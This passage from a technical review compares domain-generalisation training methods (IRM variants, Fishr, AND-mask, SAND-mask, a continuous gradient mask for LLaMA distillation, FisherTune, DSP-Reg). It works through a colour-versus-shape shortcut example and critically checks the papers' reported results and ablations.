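- **V-REx and uncentred Fishr:** Both penalties are zero exactly when the colour weight is zero. The average loss then determines the shape weight, which again gives shape alone.
- **Gradient-mean matching:** The penalty never reaches zero. If it is added to the ordinary average loss, predictions switch from following colour to following shape at λ = 80. At λ = 1,000, the weights are about 2.9 for shape and 1.0 for colour. As λ increases further, the shape weight grows without limit, an overshoot like the one in Koyama and Yamaguchi's linear example.
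- **IRM-type penalty on both weights:** Even an unlimited λ moves the weights only to about 1.12 and 1.73, so the model still follows colour. The penalty could help only if the representation also learned to discard colour.

Fish's score for shape alone is low because the gradients from both domains agree in pushing the model strongly towards using colour. The inner product is even higher, at 0.18, when both weights are zero and the model has learned nothing. Rewarding agreement strongly could therefore keep the model from fitting the data.

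These calculations use exact gradients and a convex loss, so the required penalty strengths don't transfer to deep networks. But they show that a useful penalty may need a large multiplier when the training domains differ only slightly. Ramé and colleagues used a multiplier of about 91,000 on Colored MNIST, a value tuned for IRM.

### One bound for several methods

*Moment Alignment* offers a common justification for IRM, gradient matching and Hessian matching. It starts from the transfer measure, which considers a set of classifiers that are close to optimal on the training domains. For each classifier, excess loss is the loss minus the lowest loss that any classifier in the set achieves in the same domain. The transfer measure T is the largest amount by which excess loss in the target exceeds excess loss in the source. By definition,

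target loss ≤ source loss + (lowest target loss − lowest source loss) + T

With several training domains, the source is a kind of central distribution among them. The paper then bounds T using only differences between training domains. Ignoring smaller terms, the bound is

T ≤ ½ · max over i, j of [ (a_j − a_i) + √δ · ‖g_j − g_i‖ + ½ · δ · ‖H_j − H_i‖ ]

where a_i is the difference between domain i's loss at a chosen reference classifier and its own minimum, and δ controls the size of the set. If one classifier is optimal in every domain, the first two terms disappear and only the Hessians matter. Otherwise, matching gradients reduces the second term and matching Hessians reduces the third. IRM reduces the size of each domain's gradient, which limits the second term indirectly.

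The bound requires a loss that is strongly convex in the classifier's weights, which holds for common losses with an added squared-weight penalty. It also assumes that the target is a mixture of the training domains with non-negative weights. *Moment Alignment* argues that this generally holds, because a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But this argument needs many components that can be placed anywhere, whereas a typical benchmark has two to five fixed training domains. *Moment Alignment* concedes in its limitations section that the assumption may fail or be impossible to check.

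The assumption removes most of the difficulty that shortcuts pose. Colour is more reliable than shape in any mixture of A and B, so the ERM solution is more accurate than shape alone on every target the theorem covers. Koyama and Yamaguchi give an approximate bound that allows negative weights down to −η, so it can cover targets outside the mixture. Covering the test domain would require an η above 7, and the multiplier on the gradient variance grows with η.

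*Moment Alignment* also proposes a method, closed-form moment alignment (CMA), which minimises

(1/D) · Σ_d [ R_d + α·‖g_d − ḡ‖² + β·‖H_d − H̄‖² ]

The gradients and Hessians here are the classifier's. For a softmax classifier, both have exact formulas that use the features and predicted probabilities, and only the gradient formula also uses the labels. CMA therefore avoids the extra backward passes and random vectors that Hemati and colleagues' methods use.

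The exact Hessian still takes a lot of computing resources. On PACS with a small vision transformer, a training step took 0.36 seconds with ERM, 0.68 with Fishr, 0.73 with CMA and 7.3 with the Hutchinson method. With the 65 classes of Office-Home, CMA needed about 75 GB of memory. A version that avoids storing the full matrix needed less than 14 GB but took longer. Fishr nearly doubled ERM's step time here, whereas Ramé and colleagues reported an increase of 2.7% on PACS with a ResNet-50, so overheads depend heavily on the set-up.

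### Known failures of IRM

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the best invariant predictor is a stationary point of IRM and several related objectives, then calls this result misleading. The two-feature example gives one reason for caution if we replace the colour weight w2 with a product u·v of two parameters, as in a two-layer network. When u and v are both zero, colour has no effect, and the derivative with respect to each parameter is zero because it contains the other as a factor. Shape alone is then a stationary point even of ERM, but training need not stop there, because increasing u and v together would lower the loss.

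*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites the same work for another limitation, that a linear IRMv1 is guaranteed to find the invariant classifier only if there are more training domains than spurious features. With fewer domains, a combination of shortcuts can look stable even if each shortcut varies. For example, colour might be more reliable in one domain and background in the other, while a suitable mixture of the two is equally reliable in both. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* also found that IRMv1 can fail when there are enough domains but too little data in each. The IRMv1 penalty was then close to zero, even though the predictions were not invariant.

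Kamath and colleagues examined the gap between IRM and IRMv1, which exists even with unlimited data. The gap appears in a version of the two-feature example with squared loss, where shape is right 90% of the time and colour is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. One possible model outputs 0.956 when both features are +1 and 0.294 when shape is +1 and colour is −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero in both domains, even though its output depends on colour.

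| Model, with squared loss | IRMv1 penalty | Average training loss | Loss when colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM solution | above 0 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Model with outputs 0.956 and 0.294 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Shape alone | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

IRMv1 selects the second model over the one that uses only shape, because both have zero penalty and the second has lower training loss. That model then does worse than the ERM model in the new domain, a kind of failure that Kamath and colleagues identified. All three models predict the label that shape indicates, so they are equally accurate and the second does worse only because of its confidence. Full IRM would reject the second model, because the best output for each combination of features differs between the training domains.

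Some of these problems carry over to DSP-Reg. If a shortcut is equally reliable in every training domain, no method that compares the domains can expose it, including IRM and DSP-Reg. Small samples also affect both methods. DSP-Reg has a more severe version of the gap between IRM and IRMv1, because its full-batch penalty is zero at every stationary point of ERM. Adding domains can't change that, so the condition on the number of domains matters less for DSP-Reg.

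### The claim to finer control

Han and colleagues say that IRM looks for representations that are optimal across domains, whereas DSP-Reg identifies the parameters that contribute to those representations and so gives finer control. They also argue that Fishr and gradient alignment match global statistics and treat all parameters the same way.

The claim is reasonable for IRMv1 and V-REx, which reduce each domain to a single number (the derivative with respect to a multiplier and the average loss, respectively), but it is wrong for Fishr and gradient-mean matching. Fishr computes a variance for every parameter it covers and compares each one across domains, and gradient-mean matching does the same with average derivatives. In both methods, a parameter whose statistics differ more across domains already contributes more to the penalty.

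DSP-Reg covers the whole network, whereas Fishr on a ResNet-50 covers only the last layer, which has 14,343 weights on PACS. DSP-Reg's index also measures relative variation, so a parameter with small gradients can still get a high weight, while Fishr's squared differences give most influence to parameters with large gradients. Covering every layer may not be an advantage, because Ramé and colleagues suggest that early layers may need to adapt to differences between domains, such as pixel differences between photographs and drawings.

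Han and colleagues also criticise Fishr for relying on static estimates of local curvature. But Fishr updates its variances at every training step, while DSP-Reg keeps c_k fixed for two epochs at a time. The two methods are equally local because both use derivatives at the current parameters.

A separate weight for each parameter gives useful control only if it multiplies something that depends on the domains' disagreement. One way to arrange this would be to keep c_k but replace the squared pooled gradient with the variance of the domain gradients:

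Σ_k c_k · (1/D) · Σ_d (g_dk − ḡ_k)²

where g_dk is the entry of g_d for parameter k. At the ERM solution of the two-feature example, with the loss version of c_k at 0.23 for both weights, this penalty would be about 0.0005 instead of zero. It could therefore move the solution, but the equal indices would add nothing to ordinary gradient-mean matching in this case. Han and colleagues compare DSP-Reg with a version in which every c_k is 1, but not with one that penalises this variance.

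## Blocking updates to unstable parameters instead of penalising them

A gradient mask changes the parameter updates without changing the training loss. At each step, it compares the domain gradients for each parameter and shrinks or cancels the update where they disagree. Unlike DSP-Reg's penalty, it uses this disagreement before averaging the gradients removes it. But a mask can only limit updates, so it doesn't push the model away from a shortcut it has already learned.

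### The AND-mask

ERM's pooled gradient is an arithmetic mean, so one domain with a large derivative can move a parameter on its own. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* compares this to a logical OR and looks for an AND instead. It starts from the geometric mean, which is small if any of the numbers is small. For derivatives of 0.01 and 0.49, the arithmetic mean is 0.25 and the geometric mean is 0.07. But the geometric mean isn't defined when the signs differ, and the Adam optimiser would rescale the result anyway. The AND-mask therefore keeps the arithmetic mean and sets it to zero when too few domains agree on the sign. With D domains, parameter k gets its update only if

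|Σ_d sign(g_dk)| ≥ τ·D

where g_dk is the derivative in domain d and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Setting τ = 1 requires all the domains to agree, and τ = 0 gives ERM. With ten domains and τ = 0.8, nine must agree.

This rule suppresses noise quickly. If the signs are random, all D domains agree with probability 2/2^D, which is 1/2 for two domains and 1/512 for ten. The expected squared length of the update then falls exponentially with D, whereas under plain averaging it falls only as 1/D.

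### Spirals, wrong labels and a platform game

The main test of the AND-mask is a synthetic dataset in which each input has 34 numbers. Two of them give a position on one of two interlocking spirals, and in every domain the label depends on which spiral it is. The other 32 are a shortcut. Each of the 32 training domains has its own random vector, which appears in the inputs of one class and, with its sign reversed, in those of the other. A linear rule on these 32 numbers classifies the training data perfectly, while separating the spirals requires a complicated boundary. In the test data, the shortcut numbers are random.

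Ordinary networks did no better than chance on the test data, even with dropout, batch normalisation or penalties on the weights. A method that trains features to hide the domain also failed. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. It worked best with τ = 1 and a penalty on squared weights. The penalty helps suppress neurons that happen to respond to the shortcut at the start of training.

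The dataset suits the mask well because a weight attached to one of the shortcut numbers tends to get a positive derivative in about half of the domains and a negative one in the rest. If the signs were fully random, the chance that all 32 agree would be about one in two billion.

Other experiments in the paper applied the mask to data without such convenient domains:

- **Random labels:** A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled labels, in batches of 80, memorised them under ordinary averaging. Treating each image as its own domain and raising the threshold slightly prevented this. With the correct labels, the network still learned and generalised.
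- **Partly wrong labels:** With 25% of the labels shuffled, the ordinary network memorised the wrong ones and its test accuracy peaked early and then fell. With the mask, test accuracy rose slowly but steadily.
- **CoinRun:** A network learned to imitate a skilled player of this platform game from 1,000 situations in each of 64 levels, and was tested on 2,000 levels. After 1,024 trials of different settings for each method, the ten best masked runs had lower test losses than the ten best runs with ordinary Adam.

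The first two experiments concern memorisation, where the errors have no common pattern. A shortcut such as colour does have one.

### Where the AND-mask stops in the two-feature example

When both weights are zero, the derivative for colour is −0.40 in domain A and −0.30 in domain B. The signs agree, so the mask lets the model learn colour. The same happens if training starts from the model that uses only shape, because colour's derivatives are again negative in both domains.

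The mask blocks increases in the colour weight only once they stop reducing the loss in one of the domains. Starting from zero with very small steps, the weights stop at about 0.90 for shape and 1.34 for colour, compared with 1.10 and 1.73 for ERM. There, A's derivative for shape and B's derivative for colour have reached zero, so increasing either weight further would raise the loss in one domain while lowering it in the other. Colour still has the larger weight, so the model predicts from colour and gets 10% accuracy in the test domain.

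The mask thus stops training early without changing which feature the model relies on. It can remove a shortcut whose direction varies between domains, as in the spirals, but colour's correlation with the label has the same sign in A and B and differs only in strength. Arjovsky and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST has the same structure.

### Dead zones

The region where the signs disagree is an example of what *SAND-mask* calls a dead zone. The mask cancels the update there even though the pooled gradient isn't zero. With D domains there are 2^D possible sign patterns, and τ = 1 allows only the two in which every sign is the same. It blocks (2^D − 2)/2^D of the patterns, which is 50% for two domains, 75% for three and over 99.99% for 16. The share of real updates blocked is smaller when the domains have something in common to learn, because their gradients then agree more often than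 random ones.

According to *SAND-mask*, the AND-mask gets through dead zones mainly by momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next one. With a momentum of 0.9, a parameter whose gradient becomes zero still moves 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 times its last step. In the paper's tests on the spirals, the AND-mask failed without momentum. Its accuracy also fell when noise was added to the spiral coordinates, and varied with the network's starting weights. These problems arise partly because the rule counts every sign equally, whatever the size of the derivative, so a derivative of −0.0001 in one domain can block an update even when the derivatives in all the others are large and of the opposite sign.

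### How SAND-mask weighs agreement in size

SAND-mask replaces the yes-or-no rule with a factor between 0 and 1:

m_k = max(0, tanh[(|average sign| − τ) / σ_k²])

Here σ_k² is the variance of the domain derivatives divided by the square of their mean. This is the square of a coefficient of variation, like DSP-Reg's c_k, but it uses the average derivatives with their signs instead of the average squared derivatives. The factor is close to 1 when the derivatives agree in both sign and size. For two domains and τ = 0.9, it works out as follows:

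| Derivatives in the two domains | AND-mask | SAND-mask |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 and −0.3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 and −0.1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| −1.0 and −0.1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| −0.1 and +0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row matches colour at the start of training in the two-feature example, so SAND-mask leaves colour's update almost unchanged at that point. As B's derivative approaches zero, the factor falls to about 0.1, so colour is learned more slowly. With two domains and a positive τ, opposite signs still give a factor of zero, so the dead zone is the same and training with small steps stops at the same weights. With more domains, SAND-mask can shrink dead zones, because a lower τ then lets some mixed sign patterns through at a reduced rate.

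On a version of the spirals with 16 domains, SAND-mask did worse than the AND-mask. The table gives test accuracy when the settings were chosen on the training domains or on the test domain:

| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8% | 94.2% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 89.0% |
| AND-mask | 88.0% | 97.3% |
| SAND-mask | 49.2% | 91.1% |

ERM's 94.2% is surprising, since ordinary networks did no better than chance in the original experiment. The new version has fewer domains, but the result shows that ERM can learn the spirals with the right settings. One can't identify those settings from accuracy on the training domains, because a network that uses the shortcut also scores well there. The AND-mask's main advantage here is that it works with settings that can be chosen without the test data. Neither mask shows a similar advantage on the photo datasets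 in DomainBed.

*SAND-mask* also acknowledges a weakness of masks. The loss contains no term for agreement between domains, so minimising it still favours a better fit to the training data even when this makes the model generalise worse.

### How Adam changes the effect of a mask

Adam divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the square root of its average recent squared gradient. If a mask multiplies one parameter's gradient by 0.1 at every step, both quantities shrink to a tenth of their size, so the factor cancels and the parameter moves as fast as before. The mask slows the parameter only when the gradient is so small that the constant Adam adds to prevent division by zero affects the result.

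A factor that changes during training does have an effect because, with the usual settings, Adam averages the gradient over roughly the last 10 steps and the squared gradient over roughly the last 1,000. If the factor drops from 1 to 0.1 late in a long run and the gradient is otherwise constant, the parameter's updates shrink to about a tenth of their former size within 50 steps. They recover to 41% of that size 3,000 steps after the drop and to about three quarters after 5,000.

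A factor of zero at every step can't cancel in this way, so *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* settled for a mask of zeros and ones. Adam still weakens a mask that blocks a parameter only some of the time. If the same gradient gets through on a quarter of the steps, the average gradient falls to a quarter, but the square root of the average squared gradient falls only to a half. Adam divides the first by the second, so the parameter moves at about half speed instead of a quarter.

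The paper's code also has an option to scale up the surviving gradients in each layer to make up for the blocked ones. With this option on, the mask redirects training more than it slows it down.

### A continuous mask for language models

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) uses a mask when training a small language model on worked solutions from a larger one. Its method shares the abbreviation IGA with Koyama and Yamaguchi's gradient-mean matching. The domains are the subjects of the problems. For example, the small model might learn to solve arithmetic problems about money but fail on the same arithmetic in a question about drug doses.

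The training data came from 50,000 reasoning problems. GPT-4.5 extracted the logical structure of each problem as a graph of statements and dependencies. It then wrote four versions of the problem, one each for mathematics, medicine, law and science, with step-by-step solutions, and checked that they matched the graph. After filtering, 39,000 groups of four remained, and 80% of them were used for training.

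The student was LLaMA-2-7B with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns a change to it, A·B, where A has only 16 columns and B only 16 rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each training step has five parts:

1. Compute the gradients of A and B separately for the four subjects.
2. Combine the two gradients for each subject into one matrix of the same size as W.
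3. For every entry of these matrices, compute the mean ḡ and the variance V across the subjects.
4. Multiply ḡ by exp(−τV), with τ = 0.5.
5. Find the closest matrix of rank 16, split it into a gradient for A and one for B, and pass these to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

Cheng and colleagues mask the full-size matrix because a conflict between subjects may not show up in A or B alone. Their printed formula for the second step multiplies matrices whose dimensions don't match. If G_A and G_B are the gradients of the two factors, a working version is G_A·B + A·G_B, the first-order change in the product A·B.

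The table shows accuracy on the part of each benchmark that differs from its training data. Pareto-GS, another method that reconciles conflicting gradients, was the best of the eight alternatives.

| | Plain fine-tuning | SAND-mask | Pareto-GS | Continuous mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARB (graduate-level problems) | 65.1% | 71.4% | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| LogiQA 2.0 (logic questions) | 61.2% | 66.8% | 69.3% | 74.8% |
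| ReClor (reading and logic) | 70.3% | 74.3% | 76.5% | 82.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 58.4% | 62.9% | 65.8% | 71.6% |
| Consistency score (lower is better) | 0.142 | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.031 |

The consistency score measures how much the network's internal representation changes between the four versions of a problem. It averages the second-to-last layer's activations over the text, adds up their variances across the versions, and averages the result over 500 groups. The drop from 0.142 to 0.031 suggests that the masked model represents the versions more similarly. But the score depends on scale, so halving every activation would divide it by four without making the model more consistent. A network that represented every problem identically would also score zero, the best possible score.

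The different part of ARB comes from leaving law and biology out of training. But the rewritten problems include legal cases and biological inference, so these subjects were not new to the model.

### Separating the data from the mask

The method changes both the training data and the updates. Cheng and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time and reported the average effect on ARB, LogiQA and ReClor, where the full method averages 78.8%:

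| Variant | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| AND-mask instead of the continuous mask | −2.1 |
| τ = 2.0 | −2.4 |
| Two subjects instead of four | −2.6 |
| τ = 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Four subjects, no mask | −4.1 |
| Mask applied directly to the gradients of A and B | −4.7 |
| Unrelated problems grouped together | −5.8 |
| One subject | −12.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −13.2 |

Going from one subject to four without a mask accounts for 8.4 of the 12.6 points, so the extra data contribute about twice as much as the mask. Masking A and B directly is slightly worse than using no mask. If these figures are right, the mask helps only when combined with the full-size matrix and the projection back to rank 16.

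Some of the results are hard to reconcile, though. According to the paper, plain fine-tuning also uses the full set of rewritten problems but ignores the groups. It should therefore be almost the same as the four-subject variant without a mask, yet it scores 65.1% on ARB and that variant scores 75.1%. This unexplained 10-point gap is larger than the effect of the mask.

In a test for leaked data, accuracy on ARB rose from 79.4% to 89.2%, above GPT-4.5's own 88.7%, when different versions of the same problem could appear in both the training and test sets. ARB is a separate benchmark, so such a leak should affect it only if the problems GPT-4.5 rewrote included some from ARB.

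The drops are also unusually uniform across the three benchmarks. Grouping unrelated problems lowers the score by exactly 5.8 points on each, and switching to the AND-mask lowers it by exactly 2.1. The full method's scores have standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.6 points between runs, so one would expect the drops to differ more between benchmarks.

### Whether the continuous mask can remove a shortcut

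Because the factor exp(−τV) is always positive, the masked gradient is nonzero whenever ḡ is, and a small enough descent step still lowers the pooled loss. Before the projection, the mask therefore keeps ERM's stationary points and, unlike the AND-mask, adds no new ones. In the two-feature example with full batches, it leads to the ERM solution, which has a colour weight of 1.73.

Cheng and colleagues state in a lemma on shortcut suppression that, at the ERM minimum, the masked gradient of a shortcut parameter is smaller than the pooled one by at least a certain factor. But the pooled gradient is zero there, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. Their main theorem assumes that the loss splits into separate parts for stable and shortcut parameters. Even the two-feature example breaks this assumption, because colour's weight affects the gradient for shape.

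The mask could still change the path of training, but only if V is large enough. With τ = 0.5, it halves the update to an entry when V = ln 2/0.5 ≈ 1.4, which means a standard deviation of about 1.2 between subjects in that entry's gradient. If this were typical across a matrix of 16.8 million entries, each subject's gradient for the matrix would lie about 4,800 from the average, whereas fine-tuning recipes often cap the length of the whole gradient at 1. Even at a distance of 100, the average V would be 0.0006 and the mask about 0.9997. A few entries could have a much larger V than the rest, but most updates would pass through almost unchanged.

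At the start of the two-feature example, V is 0.0025 for colour, so the mask is 0.999.

Rescaling the gradients before computing V would solve this problem, but the paper's implementation details don't include it. Without rescaling, training should be practically the same whether τ is 0.1, 0.5 or 2.0, but the reported accuracies differ by more than two points. Either the code contains a step the paper leaves out or the differences come from something other than the mask.

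The dependence on scale also means that V isn't a good measure of conflict:

| Derivatives in two domains | V | exp(−0.5·V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and −0.001 | 0.000001 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 13 | 2.25 | 0.32 |

The mask passes the first pair, which disagrees completely, but removes two thirds of the update from the second, which mostly agrees. SAND-mask avoids this by dividing the variance by the squared mean. For the same reason, a very large τ doesn't turn the continuous mask into the AND-mask, as the paper suggests it does. The mask would block every entry whose derivatives differ at all, even if their signs agree.

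AdamW further weakens the mask's effect. If V is the same for every entry of a matrix and stays constant from the start, the mask multiplies the gradients of A and B by a constant, which AdamW cancels. Differences in V between entries can still affect the updates, because the projection mixes them before AdamW is applied. Changes in V over time can also affect the updates, because the run has only about 730 of them at the stated batch size.

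The projection has a more basic problem. It splits the masked matrix into gradients for A and B whose product is that matrix, but this doesn't determine their signs. If A and B are single numbers, both equal to 1, and the masked gradient is 4, the split can be 2 and 2 or −2 and −2. With a step size of 0.1, the first choice lowers the product AB to 0.8·0.8 = 0.64, and the second raises it to 1.2·1.2 = 1.44. Because the gradient is positive, raising the product raises the loss. The published algorithm has no rule for choosing between the two splits. Since the model evidently did learn, the code probably handles this step differently.

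### Masks for whole layers and channels

Some methods compare units larger than single weights. *Learning to Learn Domain-Invariant Parameters for Domain Generalization* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses one factor for each layer. It makes a second version of each example by mixing in the style of another example. A Fourier transform splits an image or feature map into amplitudes, which carry much of the style, and phases, which carry much of the content. The second version keeps the original phases and takes part of its amplitudes from the other example.

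They then compute the cosine similarity between the two versions' gradients in each layer. A layer whose gradients point in the same direction gets a factor near 1, and the layer with the lowest similarity in a batch gets 0. A moving average smooths these factors over many batches. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Hou and colleagues train with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale each parameter, so a constant factor slows a layer down.

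On PACS with a ResNet-18, the new examples alone raised accuracy from 79.5% to 83.7%, and the gradient factors added another 2.3 points, bringing it to 86.0%. Combining predictions from several views of each image raised it to 87.2%. The factors also added 1.7 and 1.3 points when used with two other ways of varying the style. Early layers got lower factors than late ones, so part of the gain may come from training early layers more slowly. A run with a separate fixed learning rate for each layer would test this.

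*DomainDrop* (Guo, Qi and Shi, 2023) scores a network's channels by how much they help to identify an image's domain. Each channel records where one learned pattern appears in the image. The method trains a small classifier to predict the domain from the channels' average activations. A channel's score is its activation times the classifier's weight for the correct domain. At each training step, the method picks one of the network's four blocks at random and sets a third of that block's channels to zero, choosing high-scoring channels more often. This removes the channels from the prediction and stops updates to the weights applied to them, because each weight's derivative is proportional to its channel's value. All channels are active at test time.

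DomainDrop, which includes a loss term that makes predictions agree when different channels are missing, raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on PACS from 81.0% to 86.7%. Dropping channels without that term or the random choice of block gave 85.1%. Guo and colleagues also list 84.5% for a method that drops channels at random and 85.2% for one that removes the features most useful for predicting the label. Neither targets features that reveal the domain, so much of the gain may come from making the network rely on more features. The comparison is rough because both methods have additions of their own.

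DomainDrop would not find the shortcut in the two-feature example. Red and green are equally common in A and B, so colour alone does not help predict the domain.

### Updating the sensitive parameters instead

FisherTune does the opposite of a mask and updates the parameters whose sensitivity changes most between domains. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FisherTune*, apply it to large pretrained vision models that learn to label every pixel of a street scene. They have only one training domain, so they simulate a second by randomly changing the mean and spread of the image features. For each parameter they compute the Fisher information F in the real domain and F′ in the simulated one, and then

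ΔF = |F − F′| / (min(F, F′) + ε)

where ε is a small constant. A parameter's final score adds F itself to a multiple of ΔF. Training begins with the parameters that have the highest scores and gradually includes more, while the rest stay at their pretrained values. To make the estimates less noisy, the method treats the parameters as random variables centred near those values.

For two domains, if the sensitivities are the Fisher values and both small constants are negligible, ΔF = 2c/(1 − c), where c is DSP-Reg's index. Sensitivities of 1 and 3, for example, give c = 0.5 and ΔF = 2. Because ΔF increases with c, the two measures rank parameters in the same order, but DSP-Reg penalises the highest-ranked ones and FisherTune trains them.

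The main test used images from a video game for training and three collections of real street scenes for testing. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the types of object. With the pretrained model DINOv2, FisherTune scored 66.5, compared with 61.7 for training every parameter and 64.3 for Rein, which trains small added modules. In another test, the model trained on ordinary street scenes and only 5% of its parameters could change:

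| How the 5% were chosen | Score on BDD100K (varied street scenes) | Score on ACDC (bad weather and night) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.7 | 71.0 |
| Highest F | 63.8 | 71.4 |
| Highest ΔF | 64.5 | 76.1 |
| F and ΔF combined | 67.7 | 77.5 |

Choosing parameters by ΔF alone beat choosing them at random by 5.1 points in bad conditions. This is evidence that uneven sensitivity identifies parameters that matter for a new domain, but it doesn't support treating them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues argue that these parameters need to adapt to the task, while the others hold general knowledge that training could damage. Their argument depends on the pretrained model already generalising well. DSP-Reg also starts from a pretrained network, although a much smaller one, and Han and colleagues don't test whether leaving its unevenly sensitive parameters free to adapt would work better.

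## Accuracy on unseen domains

Han and colleagues followed DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out procedure on the five photo datasets, with a pretrained ResNet-50 and three random seeds. DSP-Reg averaged 66.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ERM. Gradient-guided annealing (GGA) and GMDG, a 2024 method that uses a general training objective for several domains, came closest in their main table, both at 66.3%.

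DSP-Reg has the highest accuracy on only three of the datasets, PACS, VLCS and DomainNet, although the paper describes its performance as superior on all of them. GMDG beats it by 0.4 points on Terra Incognita and by 1.3 points on Office-Home, where SAM and a variant of SAM called SAGM also beat it.

### The margin over gradient-guided annealing

Ballas and Diou, who later developed SAGE, introduced GGA in *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025). At 100 of the training steps, mostly early ones, GGA tries 250 small random changes to the parameters. It keeps a change if the domain gradients then point in more similar directions and the loss has risen by less than 0.1, if at all. Ordinary training then continues. The search involves up to 25,000 trials, while ordinary training takes 5,000 steps on most of the datasets. Adding GGA to 17 other methods raised average accuracy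 on four datasets for 15 of them but lowered IRM's by 2.1 points.

GGA wouldn't remove the colour shortcut in the two-feature example. When both weights are zero, the gradients from domains A and B already have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so GGA's search has little disagreement to reduce. The loss also has only one minimum, so ordinary training would return to it after the search. GGA would therefore end at the ERM solution, as full-batch DSP-Reg does.

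The table compares the two methods on the photo datasets. The last column combines the two reported errors, treating both as standard errors.

| Dataset | DSP-Reg | GGA | Difference (points) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.5 ± 0.3 | 87.3 ± 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| VLCS | 80.1 ± 0.4 | 79.9 ± 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Office-Home | 69.4 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 50.7 ± 0.2 | 50.6 ± 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
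| DomainNet | 45.6 ± 0.2 | 45.2 ± 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The error margins for GGA here are those Ballas and Diou report from five seeds. Han and colleagues report the same accuracies but different error margins, including ±0.9 instead of ±0.1 on Terra Incognita.

Only the Office-Home difference is more than twice its standard error. The average difference, 0.36 points, is about twice its standard error of 0.18, so DSP-Reg may have a small real advantage. But these standard errors measure only the variation between seeds. The two groups may have used different code, hardware and hyperparameter searches, which can easily change accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

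The gaps between methods are also larger on some individual domains than on average. On PACS, Han and colleagues' appendix puts DSP-Reg 2.6 points ahead of GGA on cartoons and 1.9 points behind on art. The appendix reports an average of 87.3% for GGA, but its four GGA accuracies average 86.9%, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

### What the PACS ablations show

Han and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method, but only on PACS:

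| Version | Accuracy on PACS | Gain over no penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DSP-Reg | 87.5% | 2.0 |
| Every c_k set to 1 | 85.8% | 0.3 |
| c_k computed once, at the start | 85.7% | 0.2 |
| No penalty | 85.5% | 0 |

The results for the reduced versions are reported without error estimates. If each version varies as much as the full method does (±0.3), the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.4. The 1.7-point gap between the full method and equal weights would then be too large to attribute to the choice of seeds, but gains of 0.2 or 0.3 points could easily be noise.

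Values of c_k from the start of training, when the network has learned only from ImageNet, work no better than equal weights. Almost all of the gain therefore seems to depend on recomputing c_k as the network learns. This fits the idea that c_k measures something about the features the network learns from the training domains.

The advantage could also come from how the penalty changes during training, rather than from identifying which parameters vary. Most of the c_k values that Han and colleagues plotted fell during training, so the full method's penalty weights shrink over time, while the two alternatives keep theirs fixed. A simple control would give every parameter the current average of c_k, which would reproduce the schedule without distinguishing between parameters.

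The settings may also favour the full method. Han and colleagues report tuning λ and the update interval on validation images from the training domains, but the plots that support their choices show average accuracy on PACS, apparently on the held-out domains. If they chose the settings from those plots, they tuned on test data, and PACS is a poor benchmark for measuring the gain.

With photos held out, accuracy is 97.2% without the penalty and 98.9% with it, so the penalty appears to remove about 60% of the remaining errors. This is surprising because the pretrained network already handles photographs well, which should leave little for a new training objective to improve. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives this explanation for its own nearly equal accuracies with photos held out. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached 95.1% with ERM, 95.2% with IRM and 95.0% with the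 paper's new method.

Even a clean result on PACS, where the domains differ mostly in style, would not show whether c_k helps on the other datasets. DSP-Reg's largest gains over ERM in the main table are on DomainNet (4.7 points) and Terra Incognita (4.6 points), and without ablations on those datasets, readers can't tell whether c_k contributed to them.

### Two sets of ERM results

The size of the gain over ERM depends on which of Han and colleagues' ERM figures one uses:

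| Dataset | ERM, main table | ERM, appendix | DSP-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 43.8% | 45.6% |
| Average | 63.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |

With the appendix figures, the average gain falls from 3.4 to about 2.9 points. The gain on DomainNet falls from 4.7 to 1.8 points, and the gain on PACS rises from 2.0 to 3.3.

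The two sets seem to come from different earlier experiments. The main-table accuracies match those that Ramé and colleagues list for ERM with training-domain selection. The appendix figures for PACS, VLCS and Office-Home match those in *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023), which gives ERM an average of 64.2%. DSP-Reg's gain over that average is 2.5 points.

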